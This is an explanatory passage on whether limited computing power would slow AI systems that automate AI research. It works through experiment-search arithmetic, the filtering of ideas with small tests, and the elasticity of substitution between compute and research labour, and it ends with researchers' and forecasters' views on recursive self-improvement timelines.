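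### Ten times the ideas, the same computers

The 2015 example shows why test size matters. Suppose a laboratory had 20 promising parts and knew that the right design used six of them, which gives 38,760 possible combinations. Training the smaller 2017 transformer took about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the hypothetical laboratory with 100,000 modern processors could test every combination at that size in less than an hour. If the parts in each combination could also be connected in 1,000 ways, the search would take 37 days.

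If the right design looks ordinary until the model is as large as GPT-3, each test takes the whole laboratory about two hours. Testing the 38,760 choices would then take more than nine years, even with only one way of connecting the parts. Adding researchers would not shorten this unless they could tell which choices to skip.

Laboratories use small tests to decide which ideas to test at a large scale. Suppose one idea in 100 is good, and that 90 percent of good ideas and 10 percent of bad ones pass a small test. The laboratory can run ten large tests a year, which are always accurate. Now suppose AI begins to generate ideas and run small tests ten times as fast.

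| Situation | Ideas a year | Ideas that pass the small tests | Large tests a year | Good ideas confirmed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 11 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Ten times as many ideas | 1,000 | 108 | 10 | 0.8 |
| The same, with a second kind of small test | 1,000 | 18 | 10 | 4.5 |

In the second row, having ten times as many ideas does not increase the number of good ideas confirmed, because the large tests were already all in use and the share of good ideas among the candidates has not changed. In the third row, every idea that passes the first test must also pass a second, equally accurate one. The laboratory then confirms more than five times as many good ideas with the same ten large tests.

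The third row assumes that errors in the two small tests are unrelated. If a good design does badly in the first test because the model is too small to show its strengths, it will probably do badly in the second for the same reason, and the laboratory will still reject it.

Researchers use the word "taste" for skill at guessing which ideas will work at large scale. According to TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, much of the discussion after METR's report treated taste as the main ability that still makes humans necessary. An AI with better taste than people would get more out of the same ten large tests. But it would be hard to train, because it would need to learn from the results of large runs, and there are few of those. Past runs would help, but most of them involve transformers.

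AI can also get more work out of each chip. Lambert expects agents to bring chips close to their maximum speed within a few years, since speed is easy to measure. This would allow more large tests. If a laboratory's chips now run at 40 percent of their maximum, perfect software would allow two and a half times as many tests. To run more than that, the laboratory would need more chips or better ones.

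### Can research work replace computing power?

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Taxis and buses are easy to substitute for each other, while left shoes are no substitute for right ones. If K is the computing power for experiments and L is the amount of research work, a standard formula for the output of research is

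output = (½ K^r + ½ L^r)^(1/r)

The elasticity is 1 / (1 − r). The table shows what happens to a search that would otherwise take five years if research work rises tenfold and computing power stays the same. The halves in the formula reflect an assumption that the two inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity | Speed-up from ten times the research work | Five-year search now takes | Speed-up from unlimited research work |
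|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.3 | 1.2 years | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 years | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 years | 2 |
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 5 years | 1 |

Cotra uses an elasticity of 1 to calculate how productive Anthropic's researchers must have become. If the true figure is 0.5, adding AI researchers without adding computers could at most double the speed of research.

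In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research staff and computing power. They collected data on both inputs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the mix changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. In their basic version, the two inputs were substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. In the other version, they measured computing power by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model it could run. That number grew much more slowly than total computing power because frontier models kept getting larger, and the two inputs looked like complements, with an elasticity below 1.

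The data therefore support either side, depending on whether useful experiments must get larger as the best models do, which was also uncertain in the 2015 example. The data also cover only four companies, in years when people did nearly all the research. A laboratory with a hundred times as many researchers as today might find ways to save computing power that no company has yet had a reason to look for.

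According to Noahpinion's summary of work by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, AI progress has sped up, but each unit of it has cost more than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Both effects would reduce the benefit of automated research even if computers were plentiful.

METR found that Anthropic's progress has doubled, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But Anthropic's supply of computers was growing the whole time, so METR's data can't show what AI researchers would achieve with a fixed supply. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, mentions critics who point out that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing even faster than its models' abilities.

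People who train models report several bottlenecks. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion that Patel hosted in September 2026, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times as productive, because research slows to the pace of whatever the model does worst, such as judging ideas or checking its own work. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, thought much depends on how far today's transformers and reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on a chip. Nobody knows that distance, and if it is short, even a perfect search would find little improvement.

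Forecasters who have thought about these limits still disagree. After METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040, still gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put that chance above 50 percent.
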